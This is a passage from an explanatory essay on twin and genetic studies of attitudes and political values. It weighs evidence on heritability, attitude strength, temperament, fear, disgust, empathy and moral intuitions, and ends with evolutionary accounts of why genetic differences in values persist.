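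Individual attitudes changed by 0.71 points on average for the highly heritable topics and 0.91 for the others. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and Schwab calls it marginal (p = 0.08). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.15.

The results for whole groups were clearer. Schwab divided the spread of opinion in each group after the discussion by the spread before it. The average ratio was 0.70 for less heritable topics and 1.02 for highly heritable ones, so opinions converged only on the less heritable topics. He compared 24 of the 32 groups, leaving out five that had agreed from the start and three with extreme values.

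The small number of topics is a bigger problem than the number of students. Schwab names only four highly heritable topics and two less heritable ones. Abortion and the death penalty differ from birth control and castration in many ways besides heritability, such as how often people have already argued about them. Testing more students would measure the gap between these topics more precisely but would not show that heritability caused it.

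Schwab's and Bourgeois's studies together make the finding about groups the best supported of the set. No replication of Tesser's results on response times, choosing agreement or bodily arousal seems to have been published since 2010.

### Twins who rated their own attitudes

Schwab took his estimates from *The heritability of attitudes* (Olson and colleagues, 2001), which surveyed 195 identical and 141 same-sex fraternal pairs of Canadian twins. The twins rated 30 things, from the death penalty to roller coasters. For one item, quoted in the Japan Times' *Unraveling the nature of the beast* (2001), they completed the sentence "My overall attitude to doing crossword puzzles is" on a scale from extremely favourable to extremely unfavourable. Olson and colleagues grouped the 30 ratings into nine factors, six of which were significantly heritable. Experiences that twins didn't share accounted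 for most of the variance.

Olson and colleagues measured heritability and strength in the same people, so they did not have to use estimates from another country. They found "some evidence" that highly heritable attitudes were stronger. Schwab reports that heritability accounted for 25% of the variance in the importance and strength of attitudes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.50. If this is a correlation across the 30 items, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.7.

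The researchers also looked for inherited traits that might lie behind the attitudes, including personality, physical characteristics and academic achievement. Several of these overlapped genetically with the heritable attitude factors. Scientific American's *Genes May Hold Sway over Opinions* reports that the researchers thought a direct link from gene to attitude very unlikely. They gave the example of people with naturally good coordination and strength, who may succeed at sport and so come to like it. After years of winning, such a person could like sport very strongly without any gene specifying that attitude.

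The geneticist Lindon Eaves, who had worked on the British study, was cautious about this one. In comments published by Science and Religion News Service (2001), he called the samples relatively small and the details of the analysis sketchy. He accepted that the study replicated the finding that genes influence social attitudes, but said it did not replicate earlier estimates of the effects of the shared home and assortative mating.

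### Whether genes affect how strongly people hold a view

Tesser compared attitudes with each other. Researchers can also compare people, and ask whether genetic differences help explain why some are strong partisans and others barely care. Genes could affect how strongly people support a side even if they had no influence on which side they take.

Settle, Dawes and Fowler (2009), in *The Heritability of Partisan Attachment*, studied strength of partisanship in 278 identical and 75 fraternal twin pairs at a twins' festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. They folded the standard seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican in the middle, so that strong supporters of either party got the same score. Strength of partisanship correlated at 0.46 for identical twins and 0.16 for fraternal twins. Their model gave a heritability of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57) and no effect of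 the shared environment.

They found no significant genetic influence on which party people supported, and concluded that the strength of partisanship is heritable but the choice of party is not. They compare this with religion, where several studies found that devoutness was heritable but denomination was not. This would fit the sensitivity reading, since genes would affect how readily a person becomes attached to a group, and the person's surroundings would determine which group.

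But their data do not support such a sharp contrast. The estimate for direction was 0.30, with an interval from 0 to 0.71, so it could easily be as high as the estimate for strength. Dropping either genes or the shared environment from the model of direction made the fit only slightly worse (p = 0.10 for each). The later study of Minnesota twins found that party identification was heritable. The Ohio pairs were also volunteers at a festival that celebrates being a twin, and they may influence each other more than most twins do.

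Settle and colleagues also tested whether genes influence how extreme people's ideology is, which might have explained the result for partisanship. The heritability estimate was 0.13 and not significant, so genes don't seem to make people intense about politics in general, although the interval is again wide, from 0 to 0.51.

Lewis and Bates (2017), in *The temporal stability of in-group favoritism is mostly attributable to genetic factors*, measured the same twins more than once to test how stable their preference for their own group, such as their religion or ethnic group, was over time. Genes accounted for 74% of the stability in how people ranked relative to each other, while changes came almost entirely from experiences the twins did not share. This is better evidence about lasting attitudes than a discussion lasting less than an hour. But random measurement error looks like change that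 twins do not share, so some of the measured change may not be real. The study also doesn't show that more heritable attitudes last longer than less heritable ones.

### Noisy questions and familiar topics

Tesser's borrowed estimates came from British twins surveyed in the early 1970s, and heritability can differ between populations. The estimates were also imprecise. The standard error for one item is around 0.13 with 400 identical and 300 fraternal pairs, and about 0.19 for Olson and colleagues' sample, so some items classed as highly heritable probably weren't. But random errors like these usually hide a real link between heritability and strength instead of creating a false one. Olson and colleagues also found that attitudes ranked broadly similarly by heritability in Canada, with the death penalty, voluntary euthanasia and organised religion high in both countries.

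It is more worrying that something else could raise both heritability and strength, and the obvious candidate is how reliably a question measures an attitude. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that is not random error. Error makes both kinds of twins less alike, so the correlations and the heritability shrink in proportion:

observed h² = reliability × true h²

If an attitude's true heritability is 0.50, researchers will estimate it at 0.45 with a question whose reliability is 0.90, but at only 0.25 with one whose reliability is 0.50. The reliability of single ratings can vary by about this much, since the measurement error that Hatemi and colleagues found in their attitude items implies reliabilities from 0.47 to 0.86. Two equally heritable attitudes could therefore be placed in different categories because one question was vague.

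The same random error makes attitudes look weak. People who have no settled answer are likely to hesitate, and to give a different answer later. In Schwab's experiment, the ratings would have changed somewhat even if nobody had influenced anyone. Schwab found average changes of 0.71 and 0.91 points. Random error alone would produce these changes if answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and reliabilities of about 0.82 and 0.71, respectively.

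Error can't explain everything, though. Those reliabilities would reduce a true heritability of 0.50 to 0.41 and 0.36, a small gap. Students who rate the same item twice within an hour may also remember their first answer. And random error would not make a group's opinions converge or move people toward a false norm.

It is also unclear whether inconsistent answers should be treated as measurement error. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* recalls a dispute between the political scientists Philip Converse, who found that people's political attitudes were very inconsistent over time, and Christopher Achen, who attributed much of that inconsistency to measurement error. If the questions are bad, researchers should correct for reliability. If people have no real opinion, their inconsistency is a sign of a weak attitude, and a correction would remove part of what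 Tesser was trying to explain. Asking people the same questions several times, in different words, would help to distinguish bad questions from weak attitudes.

Familiarity with a topic could also produce the link. Schwab suggests reversing Tesser's interpretation. As people in a group hear about the same issue and keep judging it, their experience of it becomes more alike, which raises heritability just as a uniform upbringing does. A reader commenting on *Making fine distinctions in understanding hereditability of attitudes*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, makes a similar suggestion. Everybody has heard the arguments about abortion, and people also have stronger views on it than on things they rarely think about. Heritability and strength would then rise together because the topic is well known. Schwab proposes testing this in the laboratory, where researchers can control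 how much people learn about something new.

Twins may also talk more about topics they care about. If identical twins do this more than fraternal twins, heritability estimates will be too high for attitudes to those topics, but not for attitudes to topics they don't discuss.

Some evidence suggests that people have thought more about heritable attitudes. In *The Biological Roots of Complex Thinking*, Conway, Dodds and colleagues (2011) coded more than 2,000 responses for integrative complexity, a measure of how far people recognise different sides of an issue and connect them. They used heritability estimates from two separate twin research programmes and found with both that people wrote in more complex ways about the more heritable topics. Most of this link remained after they controlled for attitude strength. The result fits poorly with the idea that heritable attitudes are gut reactions,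 but it is what we would expect if people had more practice in arguing about those topics.

Strong attitudes can also affect people's social lives, whatever the origin of those attitudes. *Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate* found that liking someone better predicted wanting to spend time with them when the attitudes involved had features of strength, such as personal importance. This explanation doesn't involve genes, so Tesser's finding about friends and spouses could come from the importance of the topics alone.

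### Whether to distrust heritable beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson drew a more radical lesson from the Canadian twin data in his blog post *Beware Heritable Beliefs*. He reported that genetic differences explained 66% of the variance in attitudes about life (such as abortion and euthanasia) and 55% in attitudes about equality (such as immigration and gender roles), but none in attitudes about intellect or punishment. He asked whether people whose genes incline them toward a particular view of abortion are likely to be more accurate about it. If you can't think why they would be, he argued, you should conclude that the process that produced your belief was random with respect to the truth, and reject the belief as biased.

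Gelman replied that Hanson's line between genetic and non-genetic attitudes was probably too sharp, because the zeros seemed to be estimates that were not statistically significant. Hanson answered that he had read the zeros as best estimates. The results for single items support Gelman's view. Scientific American lists attitudes toward reading books and the death penalty among those most closely linked to genes, but they belong to the intellect and punishment groups, whose heritability Hanson put at zero.

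A better objection is that upbringing is often just as unrelated to the truth. A woman who opposes abortion because she grew up in a devout village has no more reason to trust the source of her view than one who opposes it because she inherited a cautious temperament. Eaves similarly said that people wrongly associate genes with determinism and the environment with free will. Hanson could answer that some experiences, such as working in a hospital, are evidence, whereas a gene never is. That is true, but genes can also influence beliefs through evidence, for example by making a person more curious about hospitals. A heritability estimate doesn't distinguish genetic influence that works through evidence from genetic influence that doesn't.

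Philosophers distinguish evidence that *rebuts* a belief, by suggesting that it is false, from evidence that *undercuts* it, by removing the support for it. In *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, McBrayer (2018) argues that when a belief originates in something that was never evidence for it, learning about this origin can rebut or reinforce the belief but cannot undercut it. On this view, a woman who learns that her genes made her more likely to oppose abortion still has all her arguments against it. But she would have a reason to change her mind if she learned that such genes tend to lead people into error.

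McBrayer's argument seems right about beliefs for which people have independent reasons, but Hanson has a point about beliefs for which they don't. People who find that their arguments persuade only those who share their temperament, and that equally informed people with other temperaments reject them, should probably be less confident. A heritability estimate adds little to this evidence, because nearly every attitude is heritable. Applied consistently, Hanson's rule would require people to give up most of their opinions, probably including their belief in the rule.

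The rule also fits beliefs better than values. The question of whether the death penalty deters murder has a correct answer, and a person's genes might lead them to get it wrong. There may be no correct answer to whether mercy matters more than order, and liking roller coasters is certainly neither correct nor incorrect.

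## Temperament and emotional sensitivity as a route from genes to values

Tesser suspected that genes influence attitudes through factors such as body chemistry and temperament, and Olson and colleagues thought a direct link from gene to attitude very unlikely. The route researchers have studied most starts with emotion. Some small children frighten easily and take a long time to calm down, while others hardly notice a loud noise or a stranger. Temperament is psychologists' term for differences like these in emotional reaction and self-control, which appear early and last. On the sensitivity reading, heritable values develop from these differences.

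### From the genome to an opinion

Freese (2008), in *Genetics and the Social Science Explanation of Individual Outcomes*, gives a general reason to look for a route of this kind. Genes always act first on the body, which includes the brain, and can affect votes, marriages or opinions only through some bodily difference. Freese calls this the phenotypic bottleneck. A university degree, by contrast, can raise people's earnings without changing anything about them, because employers treat graduates differently. He thinks most of the bodily differences that matter for behaviour are psychological, hence his phrase "no biology without psychology". On this view, a heritability estimate is a placeholder for traits that nobody has yet identified.

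The bottleneck leaves open whether the missing trait is emotional. Freese's example of a heritable trait that affects people's success is skin colour, because employers discriminate by how dark someone's skin is. The bottleneck is also compatible with genetic specification, since a genome that specified respect for authority would also have to do so by building a particular kind of brain. Still, it helps researchers decide what to look for, and it corrects the common idea that genes only set a person up at the start. Genes also affect how people change in response to experience, so two children may learn different lessons from the same frightening event.

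Kevin Smith, Douglas Oxley and colleagues (2011), in *Linking Genetics and Political Attitudes*, proposed a chain of influence from genes to political opinions. In their model, genes affect bodily systems, including the nervous system, which affect how people process information and emotion. That processing shapes personality and broad values, which shape preferences about how a society should be run, such as how it should treat outsiders and people who break its rules. Those preferences in turn shape opinions on current issues. The environment also influences every step.

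The step from genes to temperament has the firmest support. Schwaba and colleagues describe DNA studies of personality with up to 1.14 million participants, and conclude that family environment hardly distorts the genetic effects these studies find. The same research makes a simple mechanism look unlikely. Nearly all the early findings that linked personality to a few well-understood genes, such as one that regulates the chemical messenger serotonin, failed to replicate. Many thousands of variants seem to be involved, so even fearfulness seems to have what Turkheimer calls outcome heritability.

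Genetic influence weakens with each step in a causal chain. Freese traces a possible path from genes to height, attractiveness, friendly treatment, self-esteem, and finally the age at which people first have sex, and notes that the effects of height genes should shrink at every stage. For values, if fearfulness is 40% heritable and causes respect for authority, the correlation between them might be 0.30. By the calculation used earlier for ideology and party, fearfulness would then contribute only about 0.04 to the heritability of 0.40 in the running example.

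### Comparing one twin's temperament with the other twin's attitude

As the opening section described, twin studies test whether two traits share genetic influences by correlating, for example, one twin's fearfulness with the other twin's respect for authority. We should expect genetic overlap if fearfulness leads to respect for authority, since any gene that makes people fearful would then also make them respectful of authority. But we should also expect it if respect for authority makes people fearful, or if the same genes affect the two traits separately.

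Researchers can sometimes tell these cases apart by the size of the correlations, using the *direction of causation* model. Suppose fearfulness correlates at 0.40 in identical twins and 0.20 in fraternal twins, and respect for authority at 0.60 and 0.40, as before. Suppose also that the two traits correlate at 0.30 within a person.

If fearfulness produces the respect, Anna's fearfulness predicts her twin Beth's respect only because Beth is probably fearful too, so the correlation between Anna's fearfulness and Beth's respect is 0.30 multiplied by the twin correlation for fearfulness. If respect produces the fearfulness, we multiply by the twin correlation for respect instead. If the link comes entirely from genes that affect both traits, Anna's fearfulness predicts Beth's respect as well as it predicts Anna's, because identical twins share those genes.

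| Why the traits go together | Cross-twin correlation, identical pairs | Cross-twin correlation, fraternal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fearfulness increases respect | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Respect increases fearfulness | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| The same genes affect both separately | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The last row also implies that if fearfulness increases respect for authority, a mugging that makes Anna more fearful than her identical twin should also make her more respectful of authority. We wouldn't expect this effect if only shared genes linked the two traits.

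Measurement error can easily mislead this method, and a noisy measure of temperament can hide a real effect of temperament. Suppose fearfulness does increase respect, but a third of the variance in fearfulness scores is error. The true correlation between identical twins' fearfulness is then 0.60, not 0.40, so the cross-twin correlation is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for identical twins and 0.09 for fraternal twins. The figure for identical twins is what we would expect if respect caused fearfulness, and both figures are closer to the pattern for shared genes.

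### The dispute over personality and politics

Political psychologists have usually assumed that personality comes first and shapes political opinions, but the correlations between them are modest. Sibley, Osborne and Duckitt (2012), in *Personality and political orientation*, combined 73 studies of 71,895 people and found that conservatism correlated at −0.18 with openness to experience and 0.10 with conscientiousness. *Four broad temperament dimensions* compared the political leanings of almost 40,000 people and found similar results. Conservatism correlated at 0.23 with caution and compliance with social norms, and at −0.15 with empathy and helpfulness. The 424 self-described ultra-conservatives scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher on the caution scale than the 2,237 self-described ultra-liberals, but caution accounted for only about 5% of the variance in political leaning.

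Some of these correlations may arise partly because the personality questionnaires overlap with measures of values. A scale that includes compliance with social norms is close to measuring a value. The longest standard questionnaire for openness has a set of items on values, one of which asks whether we should look to religious authorities on moral issues. *Tell Me Who You Vote for* says that this set may inflate the correlations, but that most commonly used personality questionnaires do not have the problem.

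In *Correlation not causation* (2012), Verhulst, Eaves and Hatemi applied a direction of causation model to data from twins. They concluded that personality traits and political attitudes correlate because a common genetic factor influences both, not because the traits cause people to develop the attitudes.

Steven Ludeke, then a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, noticed that some of the paper's correlations had the wrong sign. According to Retraction Watch, a website that follows corrections to scientific papers, the researchers had used a faulty codebook and read liberal answers as conservative ones. One affected measure was *psychoticism*, a scale devised by the psychologist Hans Eysenck that measures tough-mindedness, risk-taking and impulsivity, not psychosis. The paper had reported that people high in psychoticism were more conservative, when they were more liberal. It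 had also reported that people high in neuroticism, or in the wish to appear well behaved, were more liberal, when they were more conservative. Verhulst, Eaves and Hatemi (2016) corrected the paper in *Erratum to "Correlation not Causation"*. The same error had affected three other papers.

Hatemi told Retraction Watch that the direction of the relationship did not matter because the papers examined only its strength and source. He is right about the causal test. Reversing an attitude scale changes the sign of every correlation with personality, both within people and across twins, so the comparison between models comes out the same. But the direction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know which feelings lead to which opinions. The researchers had also predicted that people high in psychoticism would be more conservative, and the miscoded data seemed to confirm it, which suggests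 that it is easy to think of a plausible reason for either result.

When Retraction Watch asked Andrew Gelman about the paper, he was not convinced by it, even with the signs corrected. He said the causal analysis made no sense to him and asked why the researchers had considered only correlations above 0.2 in both sexes. That cut-off does look arbitrary. Measurement error is another reason for doubt, because it makes causation look like shared genes.

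A better test follows the same people over time. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, by Hatemi and Verhulst, used data from 7,610 Australian twins and siblings who answered questionnaires in 1980, 5,904 of whom answered again about ten years later. It also used a younger group, aged 16 to 19 at the start, in which 300 twin pairs took part again after about ten years. If personality causes attitudes, people whose personalities changed should also have changed their attitudes.

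Changes in personality hardly predicted changes in attitudes. Among the adults, an increase of one standard deviation in psychoticism went with a change of only about 0.07 standard deviations in religious attitudes and in social attitudes such as views on abortion and divorce. Among the younger group, changes in openness did not predict changes in social attitudes. Attitudes were also at least as stable as the personality traits that were supposed to cause them. In the adults, ten-year stability was 0.84 for religious attitudes, 0.82 for social attitudes and 0.80 for psychoticism.

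Hatemi and Verhulst (2015), in *Correction*, reversed the coding of the attitudes here too. This implies that the adults became slightly more liberal over the decade, not more conservative as the original paper reported. The original paper also argues against causation on the grounds that average psychoticism fell while attitudes moved the other way. The correction doesn't affect this argument, because both signs change, but the argument was already weak, since opinion in a whole country can shift for reasons unrelated to personality.

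The individual changes are good evidence that adults' personalities do not keep changing their attitudes, but they are much weaker evidence about childhood. Temperament might influence which ideas a child takes in, and the child's attitudes might then last by themselves because people keep the friends and habits that go with them. Hatemi and Verhulst considered this possibility and rejected it because it would mean that personality stops working in adulthood. That doesn't seem to follow. People's childhood accents, for example, depend on whom they grew up with and often outlast those friendships.

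Two studies of children make an early influence of temperament on politics more plausible. *Developmental Antecedents of Political Ideology* (Fraley, Griffin and colleagues, 2012) reports that among 708 American children followed from birth, temperament at four and a half predicted how conservative they were at 18. So did their parents' authoritarian attitudes when the children were one month old. A smaller study by Jack and Jeanne Block had also found links between nursery-school personality and politics two decades later. These children were not twins, so parents could have passed on both the temperament and the politics. But opinions about matters such as taxes can hardly have shaped a child's temperament at that age. Hatemi and Verhulst could answer that small children already have some kind of political leanings, for example about sharing and taking turns, and they cite studies that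 used pictures to detect such leanings in preschool children.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Hatemi and Verhulst think that genes affect physiological mechanisms that influence emotion and thought, and that personality and attitudes both develop from there as people react to their surroundings. This still allows a route through emotional sensitivity, and they deny only that the traits measured by personality questionnaires are a step on the way to attitudes. They also report that most of the genetic variation in attitudes is not shared with personality, which counts against the view that a few broad traits account for the heritability of values.

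### Authoritarianism and dominance

The psychologist John Duckitt gives a more detailed account of how personality could lead to broad political outlooks. In his model, people who value conformity tend to see the world as dangerous, which makes them more authoritarian. Tough-minded people tend to see the world as a competitive jungle, which makes them favour the dominance of some groups over others.

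Kleppesto and colleagues studied the second outlook in 1,987 Norwegian twins in *Correlations between social dominance orientation and political attitudes reflect common genetic underpinnings* (2019). They separated the wish for some groups to dominate others, which was 37% heritable, from a preference for inequality between groups, which was 24% heritable. Both were correlated with views on policies for distributing power and resources. The average genetic correlation was 0.51, while the average correlation through the twins' individual experiences was 0.08.

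If a general liking for hierarchy simply caused the policy views, those two correlations should be fairly similar, because experiences that changed the liking would also change the views. Measurement error lowers the second figure, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. If measurement error made up half of the variance attributed to individual experience in each measure, the corrected correlation would be 0.08 ÷ 0.5 = 0.16. So these results support Verhulst and colleagues' idea of a common genetic factor. They provide little evidence about temperament, though, because a questionnaire on whether some groups should be above others already measures an attitude. The heritable part may be a general view of hierarchy that people apply to different policies.

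In *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) found that, in the Norwegian twins, anxiety and avoidance in close relationships shared genetic influences with each other, and so did authoritarianism and dominance. The two pairs looked like separate systems, each with its own genetic links to trust and altruism. The researchers found no overlap between them due to shared upbringing, contrary to some theorists' view that a child who could not rely on its parents becomes both an anxious partner and an authoritarian. If the two systems are separate, feeling insecure with a partner and feeling threatened by social disorder are different sensitivities, and general anxiety is too broad a trait to explain authoritarianism.

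### Fear and threat

The most direct twin evidence on fear concerns attitudes to outsiders. *Fear as a Disposition and an Emotional State* (Hatemi, McDermott and colleagues, 2013) compared social fear with political attitudes in a large sample of twins, siblings, parents and children. According to a Brown University summary (2013), people with a greater genetic predisposition to social fear tended to show more support for segregation and anti-immigration policies. The researchers concluded that fear and these attitudes were connected mainly through shared genetic influences.

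The researchers did not claim that genes fixed these attitudes. Newspaper Rock's blog post about the study, *Conservatives fear minorities* (2013), reports that education influenced attitudes to outsiders as much as fear did, and that it accounted for much of the link between parents' fear and their children's attitudes. It quotes the researchers: "the definition of unfamiliar may shift across time and location". For example, a fearful man who went to school with the children of immigrants may not find immigrants unfamiliar.

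This design has the weakness described above, because we would expect shared genetic influence whether social fear led to hostility or the same genes made people both shy and suspicious by different routes. The study also relied on self-reports. Researchers hoped to avoid this problem by measuring fear in the body.

Oxley, Smith and colleagues (2008) seemed to have linked physical sensitivity to threat with political views in *Political Attitudes Vary with Physiological Traits*, published in Science. In a Nebraska laboratory, they showed 46 people with strong political views pictures, a few of them threatening, such as a large spider on a frightened person's face. They measured how much the participants' skin sweated and how hard they blinked at sudden loud noises. People who reacted more strongly were more likely to favour policies such as capital punishment and higher military spending,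 and less likely to favour foreign aid or liberal immigration. The study became famous, and it supplied the step from physical reactions to political views in the chain that Smith, Oxley and colleagues set out three years later.

With 46 people, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, so small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. In *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues (2020) reported a preregistered repeat of the experiment with 202 Americans, enough to almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.30. They did not reproduce the result. They also found no support for it in variations on the experiment with 352 more Americans and 81 Dutch people, or when they used disgusting pictures.

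In *The Psychophysiology of Political Ideology* (2022), Osmundsen, Hendry and colleagues ran two large replications, in Denmark and the United States, and reanalysed the published studies. They found little support for the original claim and thought that sweating was a poor measure of sensitivity to threat. When sweating was measured reliably, it seemed to reflect shifts of attention, which were unrelated to ideology. People's own reports of their feelings when they saw threatening pictures did correlate with their ideology.

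This weakens the chain, because the step through bodily reactions seemed the most biological. It doesn't refute the idea that fearful people find some policies more appealing, since sweat is a crude measure of fear. But the remaining evidence comes from self-reports, which politics could influence. A man who thinks the country has become dangerous may, partly because of that opinion, describe himself as alarmed by a picture of a burglar.

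### Disgust

Disgust presumably helps people avoid infection, and some researchers think it also influences how they see outsiders. They call the psychological defences against disease the *behavioural immune system*. *Pathogen Threat and In-group Cooperation* gives two reasons why these defences could make people wary of outsiders. Outsiders may carry unfamiliar diseases, and they may break local customs that developed partly to prevent disease. Several studies have found that people who worry more about infection have more negative attitudes to immigrants, and in some experiments, reminders of disease made attitudes more negative.

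Disgust is also heritable. In *The quantitative genetics of disgust sensitivity*, Sherlock, Zietsch and colleagues (2016) studied 1,041 female twins and 170 of their siblings and found that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variance in disgust at germs, sexual acts and wrongdoing.

Tybur, Inbar and colleagues tested the two reasons against each other by surveying 11,501 people in 30 countries. In *Parasite stress and pathogen avoidance relate to distinct dimensions of political ideology across 30 nations* (2016), they reported that easily disgusted people were more traditional, and that this link was stronger than the one between disgust and wanting some groups to dominate others. Wariness of infection therefore seems to go with keeping to local rules more than with contempt for foreigners. This matters for the question of inborn values because local rules differ between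 countries, so the same disgust would support different customs in Poland and in Japan.

*Pathogens and Immigrants* similarly criticizes most studies of disgust and prejudice for treating society as background, even though people learn from their society what is typical and what is disgusting. If newspapers and politicians describe immigrants as dirty for years, easily disgusted people may come to dislike immigrants more than other people do. A twin study would count this effect as genetic, as it would the effect of the teachers who humiliated red-haired children.

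### Empathy and callousness

Concern for other people's suffering is perhaps the feeling closest to a value. Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020) combined the results of twin studies in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*. Genetic differences accounted for about 48% of the variance in emotional empathy (sharing what others feel) and 27% in cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel). The shared environment mattered only for cognitive empathy.

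At the other extreme are children with callous-unemotional traits, who show little guilt and seem unmoved when someone else is hurt. In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds*, Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005) used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for 67% of the gap between the most callous children and the average, and the shared environment for none of it. Because this difference appears as early as age seven and hardly anybody teaches children to be callous, this is some of the strongest evidence that genes affect how much people care about others.

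*Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* (Hyde, Waller and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of 561 families who had adopted children soon after birth. Children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more callous as toddlers, even though they had little or no contact with those mothers. The effect was weaker when the adoptive mother gave a lot of praise and encouragement. So genetic differences seem to affect children's emotional sensitivity in a way that warm parenting can partly offset.

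Empathy is much more weakly linked to political and moral opinions. In the temperament survey, empathy had a correlation of −0.15 with conservatism, so it accounts for about 2% of the variance in political leaning. People who feel strongly for others can take either side on abortion, depending on whether they think mostly of the woman or of the unborn child.

### Whether moral intuitions are heritable

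Moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, holds that people have innate intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and that political differences come from people weighting these differently. If the theory is right, the weights should be stable, changes in them should lead to changes in political views, and they should be at least partly heritable. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017) tested all three predictions in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*. People's moral foundations changed considerably over time, these changes did little to explain changes in their political attitudes, and there was little evidence that the foundations were heritable.

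That would be an odd exception to the first law of behaviour genetics, and it may come from how the study measured morality. In *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, Smith and Hatemi (2020) instead used moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and found consistent and significant heritability. In *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2023) measured the foundations again in 2,020 people from two twin samples. They estimated what the separate scales had in common, which removes much of the error in each scale, and found heritabilities of 49% for concern with individuals (care and fairness) and 66% for concern with the group (loyalty, authority and purity).

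The positive results now look more persuasive, mainly because noisy scales lower heritability estimates and the 2023 study accounted for the noise. But in 2017 the moral foundations, like personality, also failed to predict changes in politics, and better heritability estimates do not change that result. Moral intuitions may also develop alongside political attitudes, from the same sources.

### Heritable feelings and learned objects

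If genes influence values through emotional sensitivity, they should mostly affect the direction and strength of people's feelings, such as whether people recoil from strangeness or enjoy it. Culture should determine what those feelings are about. This account makes predictions that researchers can test.

The home should matter more for values than for temperament, because parents teach their children what to revere but have much less influence on how easily they are frightened. Twin studies find this pattern. Schwaba and colleagues report that growing up in the same household does not usually make people more alike in personality, whereas Polderman and colleagues estimate the shared environment's contribution to social values at 0.27. This difference is compatible with genes influencing values as a by-product of temperament, while the view that genes specify values gives no obvious reason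 to expect it.

The same feeling should also lead to different opinions where the dangers differ. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2021), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat, the Political Domain, and the Country*, analysed answers from 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. People who worried about violence tended to be more right-wing on cultural questions, while people who worried about money tended to be more left-wing on economic ones. These associations varied between countries. Even within one country, one person who is sensitive to threats may want more police because they fear criminals, while another may want fewer because they fear the police.

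Culture does not seem to fully determine which values a temperament leads to, however. *Tell Me Who You Vote for* concludes that closed-mindedness goes with cultural conservatism fairly consistently across countries, while its link with economic views varies. People who dislike novelty will probably favour tradition nearly everywhere, because tradition is by definition familiar. That tradition may be Catholic in one country and communist in another. Most of the evidence comes from rich Western countries, so researchers would learn most from studying places where the old order was left-wing, such as formerly communist countries.

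Testing the same variants in several countries, as the opening section suggests, could sharpen that comparison. People's opinions can't change the variants they inherited, so a polygenic index for neuroticism would remove the worry that politics influences how anxious people say they are. If an ideal index captured the 10% of variance in neuroticism that common variants account for, and neuroticism had an effect of 0.30 on some attitude, the index would correlate with that attitude at about 0.09. A survey of roughly 900 people in each country would usually detect this. Present indices capture less, so the samples would need to be several times larger. Some of the variants may also affect attitudes by other routes. If genes do affect values through temperament, the index should predict support for whoever promises safety, whether that is a church, a trade union or a strongman.

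## Why evolution leaves heritable differences in values

Thousands of genetic variants seem to contribute to traits like fearfulness, and through them perhaps to values. It is puzzling that so many remain, because natural selection tends to remove genetic differences in anything that affects how many children people have. If fearful people had always left more descendants than bold ones, everybody should be fearful by now. Biologists have several explanations for why the differences persist, and some of these make it unlikely that genes specify different values in different people.

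### How selection removes differences

If each copy of a variant raises a person's number of surviving children by 1%, the ratio of this variant to the alternative grows by 1% per generation. For the variant to go from 1% of copies in the population to 99%, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at 25 years each. From then on nearly everybody has the variant, so it contributes almost nothing to heritability, even if nobody could develop the trait without it.

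Tooby and Cosmides (1990) concluded in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that the features selection has shaped most strongly, such as the immune system and the capacity for language, should be "inherited, but not heritable". Like having two arms, they depend on genes that practically everybody has. A large heritable difference generally suggests that the difference itself has no evolved function.

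A value's heritability is, if anything, evidence against the idea that evolution built it. If respect for authority is 40% heritable, evolution may still have given everyone a capacity for it, but it probably didn't select for the differences between people.

### Why evolution rarely builds two kinds of people

Tooby and Cosmides argue that sexual reproduction makes it very unlikely that evolution built two kinds of people, one born to respect authority and one born to resist it, if each kind needs many genes of its own.

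An inborn respect for authority would presumably need several parts, including ways to recognise who is in charge, feelings set off by that recognition, and a tendency to act on those feelings. Suppose it takes 20 particular variants scattered across the genome, and people without the trait have none of them. A woman with one copy of each passes on any given variant half the time. If her partner has none, the chance that their child inherits all 20 is ½ to the power of 20, or about one in a million, so nearly all their children would inherit an incomplete set.

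Men and women differ in many coordinated ways even though they share almost all their genes. Men carry the thousands of genes needed to build a womb, but a gene on the Y chromosome determines which of two sets of instructions the body follows. Tooby and Cosmides therefore allow two main ways for people to differ genetically in a complex psychological mechanism. A genetic switch could select one of several plans that everybody carries, or many variants could adjust a shared plan by degrees. All stomachs have the same basic design, for example, but vary in size and acidity. Everybody may likewise have the same mechanism for aggression but need different amounts of provocation to set it off.

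High heritability could support only a limited form of genetic specification, in which different genomes specify different values. If a genetic switch between values existed, it would be a single variant with a large effect, and large DNA studies would probably have found it. For personality, these studies have found only tiny effects, and Schwaba and colleagues mention a hypothesis that nearly every variant in the genome will eventually turn out to be associated with personality in some way. We would expect this pattern if genes adjust a shared plan by degrees.

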